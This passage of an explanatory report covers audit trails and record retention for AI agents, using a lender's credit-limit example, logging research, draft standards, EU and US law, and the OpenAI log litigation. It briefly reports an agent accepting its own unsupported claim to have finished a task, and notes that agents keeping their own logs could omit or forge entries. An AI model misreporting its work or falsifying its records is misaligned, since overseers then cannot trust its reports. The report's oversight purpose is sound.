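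To collect this information, engineers add a line of code above each tool that saves the tool's inputs and outputs whenever it runs. They also put a wrapper around the model that saves each prompt, response and setting. The first version of the software identifies the agent only by a name and an ID, although the format has room for version details, which the lender would also need.

Souza and colleagues apply the method to a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States. The printer builds a part in layers, sometimes thousands. For each layer, sensors collect data, a physics model predicts the effects of several possible settings, and a scoring program rates them. An agent running on GPT-4o then picks a setting. Its choice becomes part of the information for the next layer, so one bad choice can affect the rest of the part. An engineer can use the graph to trace a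 flawed layer back to the prompt or sensor reading where the error began. The evaluation was preliminary, and the live connection between the sensors and the simulation was still under development.

Even a complete set of links may show only the order of events. Alnasir (2026) points out in *AI-Driven Scientific Computing Workflows* that a record of task B following task A doesn't explain why the system chose B instead of C. The record must also include the decision rule or threshold behind the choice.

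### Right action, wrong rule

The decision rule needs its own provenance link, because an agent can make the right decision using the wrong rule. Suppose version 6 of the lending policy expired in January, and versions 6 and 7 both call for the lowest permitted limit after a missed payment. An agent that reads version 6 will cut the limit to $2,500, as version 7 requires. An agent can easily make this mistake because expired policies and unapproved drafts are often nearly identical to the current text, so a search for relevant documents will return all of them. A test that checks only the final limit will not catch the error, which will show up later when the agent handles a customer whom the two versions treat differently.

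Salas (2026), in *Correct Is Not Governed*, separates three kinds of provenance that a check on outcomes can miss:

- *Decision provenance* identifies the rules and facts that governed an action, as opposed to documents the agent merely retrieved.
- *Execution provenance* ties each completed task to evidence that someone other than the agent can check.
- *Change provenance* records which earlier work depends on a rule or fact that has since been replaced.

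For decision provenance, let C be the set of rules the agent cites and G the set of rules that were in force and applied to the case. The citations are sound if the agent cites only rules in G (C ⊆ G) and complete if it cites every rule in G (G ⊆ C). An agent that cites only version 6 fails both tests, even though it sets the correct limit.

Salas built MATRIX, a system that keeps these records around an agent, and compared it with simpler setups that used the same small model, Phi-4.

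| Measure | Without MATRIX | With MATRIX |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with the expected action | 15 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| Runs that cited a document that did not govern the case | 6 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Runs that closed a job despite missing evidence | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Tasks repeated after a policy change, over three runs | 18 | 3 |

The first two rows come from five invented scenarios, each run three times. The agent without MATRIX had explicit instructions to reject drafts, expired waivers, research notes and narrow exceptions. Its six errors came from two scenarios. In one, a harmless change to the look of an internal tool, it cited an exception and a branding standard that did not apply. In the other, a proposal involving biometric data, it cited a research note. The experiment shows that an agent can take the correct action while citing the wrong authority, but no agent in it relied on a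 draft or an expired rule.

The zero in the second row makes MATRIX look slightly better than it is. The version in that row looked up rules only when the model flagged a case as consequential. The model never flagged the harmless case, so the system could not cite the wrong document there. Another version looked up rules in every case and made two errors in 15 runs.

In the third row, the job was to approve a new supplier in six tasks. The model first reviewed its own plan, which was correct. But one task lacked the required evidence, and the agent without MATRIX accepted its own claim to have finished it. MATRIX kept the job open and, in a follow-up test, requested the missing evidence, checked the second attempt and kept a record of the failed one. In the last row, a privacy rule changed after all six tasks were done. Both arrangements ended up compliant, but without dependency links the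 only safe option was to repeat everything. After the April correction, the lender would face the same choice between rechecking every limit cut since February and rechecking only those that relied on the faulty report.

These tests are small, and Salas wrote the scenarios. A harder test used 30 sets of documents that AI models wrote and reviewed independently of Salas's rule for judging whether a set was complete. The rule blocked all 23 incomplete sets, but it also blocked all seven complete ones. The error was in the rule itself, which MATRIX enforced correctly. Salas therefore stresses that an entry in the ledger records what an institution accepted, which may be false. If a model picks the wrong policy, the system will preserve that choice and pass it on to later tasks.

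### Approvals and waivers

The people who decide which rules, models and prompts the agent may use often record their decisions only in email threads. Ojewale and colleagues put these decisions in the same log as technical events. Their design has three layers. In the capture layer, small pieces of code called emitters send an event whenever, for example, a training run ends, a prompt template changes or a safety filter blocks something. The storage layer adds each event to the end of a log. The use layer lets auditors search the log, check it for tampering and export parts of it, and can also record who looked at what.

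People add three kinds of event through a simple form. An approval authorises an action, such as releasing a new version. A waiver allows an exception to a normal control, within limits of time or scope. An attestation is a formal statement, for instance that a licence allows a certain use of a dataset. Each entry names the person responsible and gives the reason, the conditions and any supporting documents. Technical events and human decisions carry the same identifiers for the model, dataset and deployment, so a search for one deployment returns a single timeline of both.

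Suppose the lender's timeline shows that a manager approved 200 limit cuts in ten minutes on 3 March. This would look like negligence without the entry from 24 February, which records a waiver allowing managers to approve cuts in batches for two weeks while the department was short of staff. The reviewer should then ask who signed the waiver and whether the reason was good enough, but can't answer those questions from the timeline. Ojewale and colleagues acknowledge that their log establishes the order of events, and that people still have to work out cause and responsibility.

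They also wrote a small Python library to show that the design is practical. It needs few changes to existing code. They describe its overhead as modest but give no measurements.

### Records held by different organisations

The lender can't keep the whole trail itself, because other organisations produced parts of it.

| Organisation | Records it is likely to hold |
|---|---|
| Lender (deployer) | The prompt, the tool results, the policy, the approvals and the change to the account |
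| Model provider | The exact model version and serving software, and perhaps the full reasoning |
| Credit bureau (tool provider) | The report it sent, the data behind the report and any later corrections |

Each organisation also numbers its records in its own way. The lender may file the decision as review 4417, while the provider and the bureau have unrelated request numbers. An investigator may struggle to match these records by time, because on a night when the agent handled several hundred accounts, many requests would be only seconds apart.

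A shared identifier solves this matching problem. The agent creates one trace identifier at the start of the task and sends it with every request, and each organisation stores it with its own records. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) proposes that each record also point to the event that led to it and state who was acting for whom and with what permissions. Existing standards for tracing web requests can carry identifiers but would need extending to cover this additional information.

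In their example, a user asks an agent to book a cheap flight. The agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the user ends up with a business-class ticket that can't be cancelled. To get a refund, the user has to know which of the three agents went wrong. If each party recorded the request it received and the request it passed on, an investigator could find where the word "cheap" disappeared.

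Companies may not want to open their logs to each other, so Ojewale and colleagues suggest signed pointers. The credit bureau could publish a signed reference to its record and the record's hash. An auditor could then hash the lender's copy of the credit report and confirm that it matches the one the bureau sent, without seeing the bureau's database.

An identifier can't make anyone keep a record or hand it over. Kühlewind and Birkholz state that their design does not handle a service that refuses to record what happened, or an operator who colludes with all the other parties. The same identifiers could also let companies link a customer's activities across services. Still, separate records make fraud harder, because a lender that wanted to invent a missed payment would have to alter its own log and persuade the bureau to alter its log too.

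### Hash chains

Within a single organisation, a hash chain makes it harder to alter a record unnoticed. Each entry includes the hash of the entry before it. The hashes in this example are invented and shortened to four characters, whereas real ones usually have 64.

| Entry | Content | Stored hash of previous entry | Hash of this entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:14, balance tool returns $2,000 | None | 7c1e |
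| 2 | 09:15, limit tool receives $2,500 | 7c1e | b409 |
| 3 | 09:16, software sends letter to customer | b409 | 52da |

Suppose someone later changes the amount in entry 2 to $5,000. The hash of entry 2 becomes, say, 91f3, but entry 3 still contains b409. Anyone who recalculates the hashes will see from the mismatch that something changed, but they won't know the original amount unless another copy exists.

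A more careful forger would also replace b409 with 91f3 in entry 3. This changes the hash of entry 3 from 52da, but no later entry contains 52da, so the chain looks consistent again. In a longer log, the forger would have to recalculate every later entry, which a computer can do in moments. To make such forgery detectable, the lender has to give the latest hash to somebody it doesn't control, such as an outside auditor or a timestamping service. If the auditor holds 52da, the last hash of the forged chain won't match it.

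The same precaution is needed to detect entries missing from the end of the log. Ojewale and colleagues write that an auditor can replay the chain to confirm that nobody has truncated the log, but this works only if the auditor knows where the log should end. If someone deletes entry 3, entries 1 and 2 still form a valid chain. If the lender sends out a hash every midnight, it can rewrite the current day's entries until then without being caught.

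Digital signatures add another check, because only the holder of a secret key can produce them. They protect the log against tampering by a storage company or an outside attacker, but not by the lender if the lender holds the key.

### Merkle trees

Checking a single entry in a chain is slow. To connect the credit-limit cut to the hash that the auditor holds, a reviewer would need every later entry, including those about other customers. A Merkle tree avoids this by combining hashes in pairs.

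If the log has four entries, the software hashes each one to get H1, H2, H3 and H4. It then hashes H1 and H2 together to get H12, and H3 and H4 together to get H34. It hashes H12 and H34 together to get a single value, the root, which the lender gives to the auditor. To prove that entry 2 belongs to the log, the lender gives the reviewer the entry, H1 and H34. The reviewer hashes the entry to get H2, hashes H1 and H2 together to get H12, and then hashes H12 and H34 together. If the result equals the auditor's root, the entry is the one the lender originally logged.

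The proof needs one hash for each level of the tree, so it has two hashes for a log of four entries, three for eight, and one more each time the number of entries doubles. For a log of a million entries (2²⁰ = 1,048,576), it needs about 20 hashes, which take up 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. The customer's lawyer could check the entry for the credit cut without seeing any other customer's data.

Public logs of website security certificates have used Merkle trees for years. Kühlewind and Birkholz propose a similar transparency log for agents, which a separate party could run. It would issue a receipt for each record, so the lender couldn't later deny the record existed. They also suggest registering important records with more than one log, in case an operator is compromised.

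### A draft standard for agents

No agreed format exists for any of this, but one proposal is before the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) specifies a log whose entries identify the agent, its version, the session, the type of action and the outcome. The entries form a hash chain, with optional signatures. Writing the same data with its fields in a different order would change the hash, so the draft prescribes a single way of writing each entry.

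The current revision, from August 2026, adds a field that records whether the software wrote the entry before, during or after the action. An entry written afterwards can describe a check but can't prove that it happened before the action. For high-risk systems, the draft therefore requires an entry recording the authorisation before any action that changes outside data, and recommends another recording the result afterwards. For agents with verified identities, it also recommends that a separate component, such as a gateway that handles the agent's requests, write the log, because an agent that keeps its own log could leave things out. In another IETF draft, AGTP-LOG, the platform that operates the log signs the entries so that an agent can't forge its own records.

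Sharif estimates that each signed entry takes about 2 milliseconds, most of it for the signing. That delay hardly matters for an agent that waits seconds for a model's answer. An outside timestamp takes another 50 to 200 milliseconds, so he recommends requesting timestamps in batches.

The draft has a serious gap for a reviewer who wants to know the reasons for a decision. To protect privacy, it forbids raw inputs and outputs in the log and allows only their hashes. The same rule covers the agent's reasoning and the values passed to tools. An entry for the credit cut could show that the agent considered two alternatives, but not that one of them was $5,000. The lender may keep the full text in a separate system and link it to the log, but if the lender deletes that text, only the hash is left.

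The draft is an individual submission, which anyone can make, and the IETF has not endorsed it. It expires on 19 February 2027 unless Sharif renews it. It still gives August 2026 as the start of the EU AI Act's logging duty for high-risk systems, although the EU has postponed that duty. Kühlewind and Birkholz's architecture is also an individual draft. Kühlewind (2026), in *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, asked the IETF for a session to discuss new work on the subject, but the request was turned down on 6 July.

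### False and missing entries

Hash chains, Merkle trees and signatures can reveal that somebody changed an entry after it was written, but not whether the entry was true or the log includes everything that happened. Khatchadourian's logs gave a temperature of zero for requests that had never set one, and a hash chain would have preserved that error. If the software writes nothing when a policy check blocks the agent's first attempt, the chain will have no gap, because each entry still matches the one before it.

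To find such problems, a reviewer needs a record from a system that the agent doesn't control. If the card system made 212 limit changes overnight and the agent's log contains 211, an entry is missing. If the log cites a credit report that the bureau has no record of sending, the entry may be false. These checks work for actions because other systems record them. A reviewer can verify that the text of the agent's reasoning hasn't changed since 3 March, but can't independently check that the agent rejected $5,000, because no other system recorded it.

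## How long records are kept

The lender can check its agent's log against the credit bureau's records only while both still exist. Most organisations delete logs on a schedule, so a reviewer who arrives late may have nothing to compare. In the credit example, the bureau's correction arrived 48 days after the credit limit was cut. By then, the company that runs the underlying model may have deleted its copy of the agent's requests.

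### The EU's six-month minimum

The EU AI Act separates the ability to log from the duty to keep logs, and Article 12 covers only the ability. The European Commission's *Article 12* lists three purposes for automatic logs: identifying risks and substantial modifications, monitoring the system after it goes on the market, and monitoring it in use. It doesn't list explaining a decision to the person it affected.

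Article 19 (reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*) requires providers to keep the logs, and Article 26(6) (in the European Commission's *Article 26*) requires deployers to do so. Both must keep them for a period that suits the system's intended purpose and is at least six months, unless other EU or national law, particularly on data protection, provides otherwise. A lender whose customers repay over several years should probably keep its logs for much longer than six months. Banks and other regulated financial institutions must keep the logs with the documentation that financial services law already requires, so the period in that law may matter more to them.

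Both articles apply only to logs under the organisation's control. If a software company sells the lender an agent that runs entirely on the lender's servers, the software company may have no logs to keep. The language model's supplier may have no duty under Article 19 either, because the article applies to the provider of the high-risk system, and a company doesn't become that provider just by supplying a general-purpose model. So the lender can't assume that anyone else is keeping the model's outputs for six months.

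Article 12 specifies what logs must contain for only one use, remote biometric identification, such as software that compares faces in a street with a police watchlist. These logs must at least show when each use began and ended, which reference database the system searched, the input that led to a match, and who verified the result. A defence lawyer could use such a log to find the image that led to an identification and the officers who verified it. But the list leaves out the match score, the software version and any search that found nobody, so the lawyer might not learn how close the match was or how many faces the system had checked.

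The Act can also require deletion when police search recorded footage for a suspect. They must normally get authorisation beforehand or within 48 hours. If the authority refuses, they must stop the search and delete the personal data linked to it. The police file must still document that the search took place.

These duties start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone uses such as credit and recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. According to Cooley's *Digital AI omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules*, the EU delayed the first date by 16 months and the second by a year, mainly because the technical standards were late. Cooley gives 2 August 2030 as the deadline for systems intended for public authorities.

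Cooley explains that if a company lawfully sold a type of system before the deadline, it can keep selling that type without meeting the new obligations until it significantly changes the design. Companies may replace the model inside an agent several times a year, so how long an agent stays exempt will depend largely on whether regulators treat a new model as a significant change.

### Two unfinished standards

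Technical standards turn a general duty into specific instructions. If the EU cites a standard in its Official Journal, authorities presume that a company following it complies with the corresponding part of the law. Two draft standards cover logging: ISO/IEC 24970, which is international, and prEN 18229-1, a European standard that builds on it for the AI Act.

*Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported on 5 June 2026 that the international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, had reached its final draft and that the European standard, prEN 18229-1, had gone out for formal comment. CEN, the European standards body, lists publication dates of 14 June 2027 for its version of ISO/IEC 24970 and 30 May 2027 for prEN 18229-1. Companies would then have about six months before the first duties begin.

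CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 24970*, the draft of November 2025, groups the triggers for a log entry into ordinary operation, automated monitoring and human oversight. A user's request would fall under the first, a gradual change in the model's behaviour under the second, and a manager's intervention under the third. The organisation decides which events to log according to their risk. According to the introduction, developers can't fully know what is important to log until the system is running. Anything they add to the log at that point will be missing from the records of earlier decisions.

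The required contents mostly concern errors. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary from the German electrical engineering association, lists error codes, severity, retries, fallbacks and recovery steps, along with timestamps and the identity of the component. The credit cut produced no error because the agent and its tools worked as designed, so a lender that logged little beyond errors would have almost no record of it.

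The draft requires the technical documentation to include a retention policy but doesn't set a retention period. VDE adds that companies need long-term storage only for logs that serve regulatory or legal purposes.

The May 2026 draft of CEN's *prEN 18229-1* goes further. If a hazardous situation could cause irreversible harm, it requires the logs to be kept until the harm can be identified and attributed. This is a better rule than a fixed number of months because it depends on how long the harm takes to come to light, but somebody has to predict that time. A lender may regard a lower credit limit as reversible because it can raise the limit again, even though the customer may have lost a home loan in the meantime.

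The European draft's definition of an event also includes an expected change that does not happen. If a manager should have approved the cut but never did, the missing approval would count as an event.

However, the draft defines traceability narrowly. For Article 12, the logs must let an authority or the provider reconstruct enough to verify that the system matched the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. An inspector could confirm both without learning why the credit agent cut this customer's limit, so a company could follow the standard and still be unable to answer the customer's question.

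### Duties to give reasons

Other laws give people a right to an explanation, which an organisation can't provide accurately if it has deleted the information the decision was based on. The EU Court of Justice examined this right in February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because an automated check found them not creditworthy enough. The customer asked the credit-scoring company how it had reached that result.

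The Court held that the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, entitles a person in this position to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. The company must put the explanation in a form the person can understand, so handing over a complex formula is not enough. The Court suggested that it might be enough to show how much the result would have changed with different personal data. If the company believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests.

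The words "actually applied" make this requirement hard to meet from memory. To tell the customer what would have happened without the missed car-loan payment, the lender needs the original inputs and either the old version of the system or a reliable record of its rules.

The ruling doesn't set a retention period, but *Rijkeboer* (2009) gives some guidance. In that case, a man asked the city of Rotterdam to tell him who had received his personal data over the previous two years. The city had deleted the records of recipients after one year but kept the data itself for much longer. The Court found that this did not strike a fair balance unless storing the records for longer would have been an excessive burden. The case concerned records of recipients under an earlier law, so it doesn't settle how long to keep an agent's traces. By analogy, a lender would struggle to justify keeping the $2,500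 limit for years while deleting the reasons for it after a month.

This right applies to decisions made solely by automated means, so records of human involvement can also help show whether it applies. If the lender argues that a manager made the decision, a customer could answer that the manager approved 200 cuts in ten minutes, but only if the lender still has the approval times. In the 2023 *SCHUFA* case, the Court also held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if another company relies heavily on the score.

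Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right to a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right covers most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act when the decision has legal or similarly serious effects on a person, even if the decision is not fully automated. Article 86 sets no retention period of its own, so a lender that deletes its logs after six months could meet the storage duty and still have no logs left when a customer asks for an explanation in the seventh month.

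### Stated periods in US law

US law has no general equivalent of Article 12, but some older rules on credit and employment apply whether or not the organisation uses AI. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, treats many cuts to an existing credit limit as adverse actions. The lender must notify the customer within 30 days and either give the specific reasons or explain that the customer can ask for them.

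Regulation B also requires the lender to keep written or recorded information about an adverse action for 25 months after notifying a consumer. If the lender learns that it is under investigation, it must keep the records until the matter ends. The duty covers only information the lender already has, so the lender doesn't have to start recording the agent's reasoning or prompts if its software doesn't already save them.

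California civil rights regulations that took effect on 1 October 2025 require employers to keep data from automated-decision systems for four years. This includes the system's inputs and outputs, as well as data used to develop or customise it for a particular employer. The last category is unusual, but a reviewer may need it to find out why the system ranked one group of applicants lower than another.

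By contrast, the general federal rule requires private employers to keep personnel records for only one year. That is just long enough to cover the usual deadline for filing a federal discrimination charge, which is 180 or 300 days depending on the state. Once an employer learns of a charge, it must keep the relevant records until the case is over.

### What federal prosecutors will ask

On 3 December 2026, Attorney General Todd Blanche gave US prosecutors guidance on judging how companies control their use of AI. The guidance covers companies that develop, deploy or use "Super Intelligence", the administration's name for AI (Department of Justice, 2026). Prosecutors already consider a company's compliance programme, its internal system for preventing and detecting crime, when deciding whether to charge the company.

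Under the DOJ guidance, prosecutors will consider whether the company's records "permit a reliable account" of what people instructed, decided, were warned about and did, and of what the AI system did. Robinson (2026), *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did*, gives the example of an agent that changes the price in a supplier's contract, emails the supplier and books the order overnight. If the deal later leads to a federal investigation, prosecutors will want to know what the company told the agent to do and what the agent did.

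The suggested questions include whether the company can preserve evidence once an investigation begins, and whether independent staff can reconstruct an agent's actions across different systems and outside companies. Shared trace identifiers would help them do this.

The memorandum also mentions zero data retention, an arrangement in which a model provider, with some exceptions, does not store prompts and outputs after processing. Prosecutors are to consider whether choosing it was reasonable given the risks, and whether the company kept other evidence. A lender can make a good case for zero data retention if it saves its own prompts, tool results and approvals. If neither the lender nor the provider saves anything, the choice would probably be hard to defend for an agent that can change thousands of accounts.

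The guidance "creates no new legal obligations", according to its cover page, quoted in *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (Smalley, 2026), and it requires no particular recordkeeping procedure. Poor controls don't by themselves prove a crime under most statutes, and prosecutors may give a company credit for a sensible programme even if it failed to prevent misconduct. Companies' incentive to follow the guidance is to avoid charges. The guidance sets no specific retention period, and Robinson notes that it is not yet known how prosecutors will treat companies that chose short retention to comply with privacy law.

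### Prompts written by federal employees

A federal agency's duty to keep a document depends on whether it counts as a federal record. The Federal Records Act covers recorded information that an agency makes or receives in its work and that is worth preserving, for example as evidence of its decisions. As of 2026, federal employees' AI prompts qualify only in narrow circumstances, according to *Federal Employees’ AI Prompts Are Records … in Narrow Circumstances* (Ramzanali and Mullins, 2026).

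They object that agencies that don't record their AI interactions effectively shield their decisions from oversight. Suppose an official asks a chatbot for reasons to reject a grant application, copies the best one into a memo and deletes the conversation. The memo contains a reason, but without the prompt, a reviewer can't tell whether the official found it before or after deciding to reject the application.

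There is a case for keeping only some prompts, since a request to correct a comma doesn't help a reviewer understand a decision. But a prompt's importance may only become clear when somebody challenges the result, and the official may have deleted it by then. A safer rule would be to keep every prompt that contributed to a decision about a person, a contract or a policy, even if the official thought it unimportant.

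### What the AI companies keep

A deployer that didn't save its own records may hope to get them from the model provider. The table shows the main retention periods in the policies that four companies published in late 2025. The companies revise these policies often, so a deployer should save a copy of the terms in force when its agent makes a decision. An API is the interface through which a customer's software sends requests to a model.

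| Company | Consumer chats | API traffic | Flagged content | Coding agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days; up to five years if the user allows training | Up to 30 days | Up to two years; safety scores up to seven years | Claude Code follows the account's terms; a local copy lasts 30 days by default |
| OpenAI | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | Up to 30 days in abuse-monitoring logs | Longer where security or the law requires | Codex follows the account's terms and also saves sessions locally |
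| Google | 18 months by default; up to three years if a person reviewed the chat | 55 days for the Gemini API | Up to 30 days on the Vertex AI cloud service | Business editions of Gemini Code Assist do not store prompts; reviewed copies from the free edition last up to 18 months |
| Microsoft | 18 months by default for Copilot | Up to 30 days for abuse monitoring on Azure | Up to 30 days on Azure | For businesses, GitHub Copilot does not keep prompts from code editors; it keeps others for 28 days |

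AI providers often keep consumer chats longer than API traffic, although businesses are more likely to use an API for decisions about other people. For example, a person who asks a chatbot for a recipe may be able to find the conversation a year later, while a lender's API request about a customer's credit could disappear from the provider's systems in a month.

The companies can keep flagged content longest, but they flag it to detect misuse of their models. A filter that searches for malware or threats wouldn't flag a request to lower a credit limit, so the record of a seriously unfair decision would normally get the shortest retention period. Anthropic's seven-year period for safety scores wouldn't help much either, because a score shows how the filter rated a conversation without preserving what was said.

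Retention periods for coding agents' records matter even when no coding agent made the decision. Suppose the lender's engineers used a coding agent in January to rewrite the scaffolding, and the change accidentally dropped part of each credit report. By March, the default settings could have deleted the local record of why the agent made that change. The engineers would still have the code and perhaps a short description of the change.

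Providers may still store some data under zero data retention. In the late-2025 terms, Anthropic could keep the results of its safety filters and, if it detected a violation, the content for up to two years. OpenAI could keep images that its filters identified as possible child sexual abuse material. Google stored requests for 30 days if they used its search engine, and by default cached some data for up to 24 hours. Azure let approved customers turn off storage for abuse monitoring, but features that save a conversation for later use still stored it. A court can also order a provider to keep records past their usual deletion date, as happened to OpenAI in 2025.

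A lender can't rely on these exceptions as a backup, because they depend on which features it used and whether a filter was triggered. The lender may also have no right to the resulting data.

Under zero data retention, the lender can still keep a full copy of what it sends and receives, but that copy won't include any reasoning the provider hides. A lender that wants zero data retention for privacy has to turn on its own logging before the first decision.

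### When the reviewers arrive

The table below applies these periods to the credit cut of 3 March 2026, assuming the lender notified the customer the same day. The six-month row treats the EU minimum as if it already applied.

| Record or deadline | Length | Last day |
|---|---|---|
| Provider's copy of the API traffic | Up to 30 days | 2 April 2026 |
| Logs under the EU AI Act's minimum | 6 months | 3 September 2026 |
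| Lender's records under Regulation B | 25 months | 3 April 2028 |
| Customer's usual deadline to sue under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act | 5 years | 3 March 2031 |

The provider's copy could be gone before the credit bureau sends its correction on 20 April. The six-month logs would still exist when a customer complains in June, but they would have expired four months before an internal auditor reviews the year's decisions in January 2027. The lender could delete its Regulation B records almost three years before the customer's deadline to sue.

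The gap can be just as large in Europe. In Germany, many claims expire three years after the end of the year in which the claimant learned of the relevant facts. A customer who learned in 2026 why the lender had cut the limit could often sue until the end of 2029, more than three years after logs kept for six months could have been deleted.

Discrimination often takes longer to notice than an ordinary mistake, because each person sees only their own result. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a case about software that screens job applicants, a US court in May 2025 allowed notice of the lawsuit to be sent to older applicants who had applied since September 2020. The lawsuit began in 2023, and the parties had to preserve relevant evidence from then on. An employer that followed the federal one-year rule could have deleted records of the earliest applications more than a year before anyone sued.

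California's four-year retention period works better because it lasts a year longer than the three years a worker normally has to complain to the state's civil rights agency. Once a worker complains, the employer must keep the relevant records until the case ends, so the four years don't have to cover the investigation.

In physical injury claims, a missing record may soon hurt the company more than the victim. The EU's new product liability rules, which cover software, apply to products sold from 9 December 2026. If a company fails to disclose relevant evidence when a court orders it to, the court must presume that the product was defective unless the company proves otherwise. Injured people generally have three years to sue from when they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and who was responsible. They normally cannot sue more than ten years after the sale, or 25 years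 if the injury was slow to appear. A hospital software company that keeps logs for only six months would therefore be taking a considerable risk.

A legal hold, the duty to stop deleting records that may be evidence, doesn't close these gaps. In the United States, it generally starts when an organisation can reasonably expect a lawsuit. If the customer first complains in 2029, the hold will protect whatever the lender still has, but the lender could have deleted the credit report, the prompt and the manager's approval in April 2028. The hold also won't automatically stop the credit bureau or the model provider from deleting their records, so the lender has to ask them separately. For API traffic, it may have less than 30 days to ask.

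## What complete records expose about people

The lender could avoid most of these gaps by keeping every record of the credit-limit cut for five years or more, but it would then hold a detailed file on its customer. The credit report lists other debts and past addresses. The memory note shows that the customer asked about delaying a payment, and the conversation behind it may explain why. If the customer mentioned a partner's illness, the file would also contain health information about someone who never dealt with the lender. The file also tracks the manager's work minute by minute, because it includes the approval times that help a reviewer judge oversight.

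The lender can't easily leave these details out, because some of them are the reasons for the decision. A record containing only "higher risk" would reveal little about the customer, but it would also do little to explain the decision. Language-model agents make the problem worse because they take free text as input, while a scorecard uses a fixed list of numbers. A full copy of an agent's inputs therefore includes whatever people wrote.

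### What data-protection law requires

The GDPR limits such files. Under data minimisation, an organisation may process only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose. Under storage limitation, it may keep the data in a form that identifies people only for as long as that purpose requires. The right to erasure also lets people demand deletion in certain cases, for example when the organisation no longer needs the data.

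How long a lender can justify keeping its traces depends on why it keeps them. If it keeps them only to fix software faults, it will struggle to justify holding them for more than a few weeks. If it also keeps them to explain decisions and answer complaints, it can justify holding the parts that serve those purposes for longer.

An organisation can refuse a request for erasure if EU or national law requires it to keep the data, or if it needs the data for legal claims. Article 18 of the GDPR also lets a customer stop a lender from deleting a record that the lender no longer needs but the customer needs for a legal claim. With few exceptions, the lender may then only store the record. This helps only customers who know that the record exists and ask before it is deleted.

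Regulators don't treat possible lawsuits as a reason to keep everything. The UK's data protection authority tells organisations not to hold personal data indefinitely just in case it proves useful. Its French counterpart, the CNIL, recommended in 2021 a normal retention period of six months to a year for logs of who viewed or changed personal data, and longer where organisations can justify it. Those logs are much simpler than an agent's trace, so the figure is only a rough guide. The lender would probably keep debugging data for a few weeks and the evidence behind the decision for several years, and delete the rest of the conversation early.

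US law has more gaps. California limits retention similarly, but its privacy law exempts much of the customer data that banks hold under federal financial rules.

### The fight over ChatGPT's logs

A copyright case against OpenAI has tested how far a court will go to preserve and share private conversations as evidence. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, and other publishers later joined the litigation. The publishers wanted to use ChatGPT's conversation logs to show how often it reproduced their articles, and in January 2025 they asked the court to make OpenAI preserve the logs. OpenAI replied that it had no way to save only the chats that involved the publishers' work.

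On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete, including chats that users had chosen to delete. Nearly all of those users had nothing to do with the case. OpenAI called the order an "unprecedented" privacy violation, according to Law360's *OpenAI* (2025). Under an agreement that Judge Wang approved in October, OpenAI's duty to save new chats ended on 26 September 2025, but it had to keep those it had already saved.

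By then, the two sides were arguing about who could read the chats. The publishers had first proposed a sample of 1.4 billion conversations, then asked for 120 million, and finally accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) notes that the sample came from December 2022 to November 2024 and left out business and API customers. It would therefore not have included requests from an agent like the lender's.

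OpenAI wanted to search the sample of 20 million conversations and hand over only the relevant ones. Its formal objection (OpenAI, 2025) cited the publishers' own estimate that 0.001 to 0.006 percent of the conversations, or 200 to 1,200, were likely to be relevant. The others might include letters to a partner or questions about immigration status. OpenAI also pointed out that the Times had claimed journalists' privilege over some of its own AI logs. The publishers (News Plaintiffs, 2025) called the privacy concern a "pretext" for withholding evidence.

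Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample in November 2025. According to the National Law Review, she decided that three safeguards protected users well enough: reducing tens of billions of logs to 20 million, removing identifying details, and a court order restricting what the parties could do with the evidence. She also accepted that chats which did not reproduce the publishers' work could matter to OpenAI's defence. Those chats are also needed to calculate how often ChatGPT copies articles. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the decision on 5 January 2026, finding it "neither clearly erroneous nor contrary to law", as quoted in ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. OpenAI had relied on a case about wiretapped phone calls, but Stein considered the privacy interest weaker here because users had given their words to OpenAI voluntarily.

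An AI tool made more than 19 billion redactions in the chats that OpenAI handed over in December 2025. Judge Wang put the number of logs at 15.4 million, calculated that this meant over a thousand redactions per log, and called the data "unusable". OpenAI supplied a version with fewer redactions on 22 January 2026, a week before the deadline for gathering evidence. The publishers said this version still hid some of their names and web addresses, which they needed to search for.

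In a July 2026 motion for sanctions, the publishers allege that OpenAI deleted billions of chats after the lawsuit began and kept deleting them after the May 2025 order (News Plaintiffs, 2026). More than a million of the conversations chosen for the sample disappeared before OpenAI produced it, and OpenAI substituted others. The publishers also state that OpenAI had assembled 78 million de-identified conversations by June 2023, yet told the court how hard it would be to prepare 20 million. The court later ordered OpenAI to produce the larger set as well. OpenAI answered that the larger set had been available for inspection since April 2025.

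These are one side's accusations. OpenAI accused the publishers of trying to "rewrite history" and avoid proving their case (MLex, *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'*, 2026). It also described the disputed conduct as routine for a large lawsuit (Mealey's, *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs' Discovery Sanctions Motion*, 2026). In September, the parties asked Judge Stein to decide without a trial whether training on copyrighted work is fair use. As of 11 November, he had not ruled but had accepted 56 briefs from outside groups (Hendrix, *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*, 2026).

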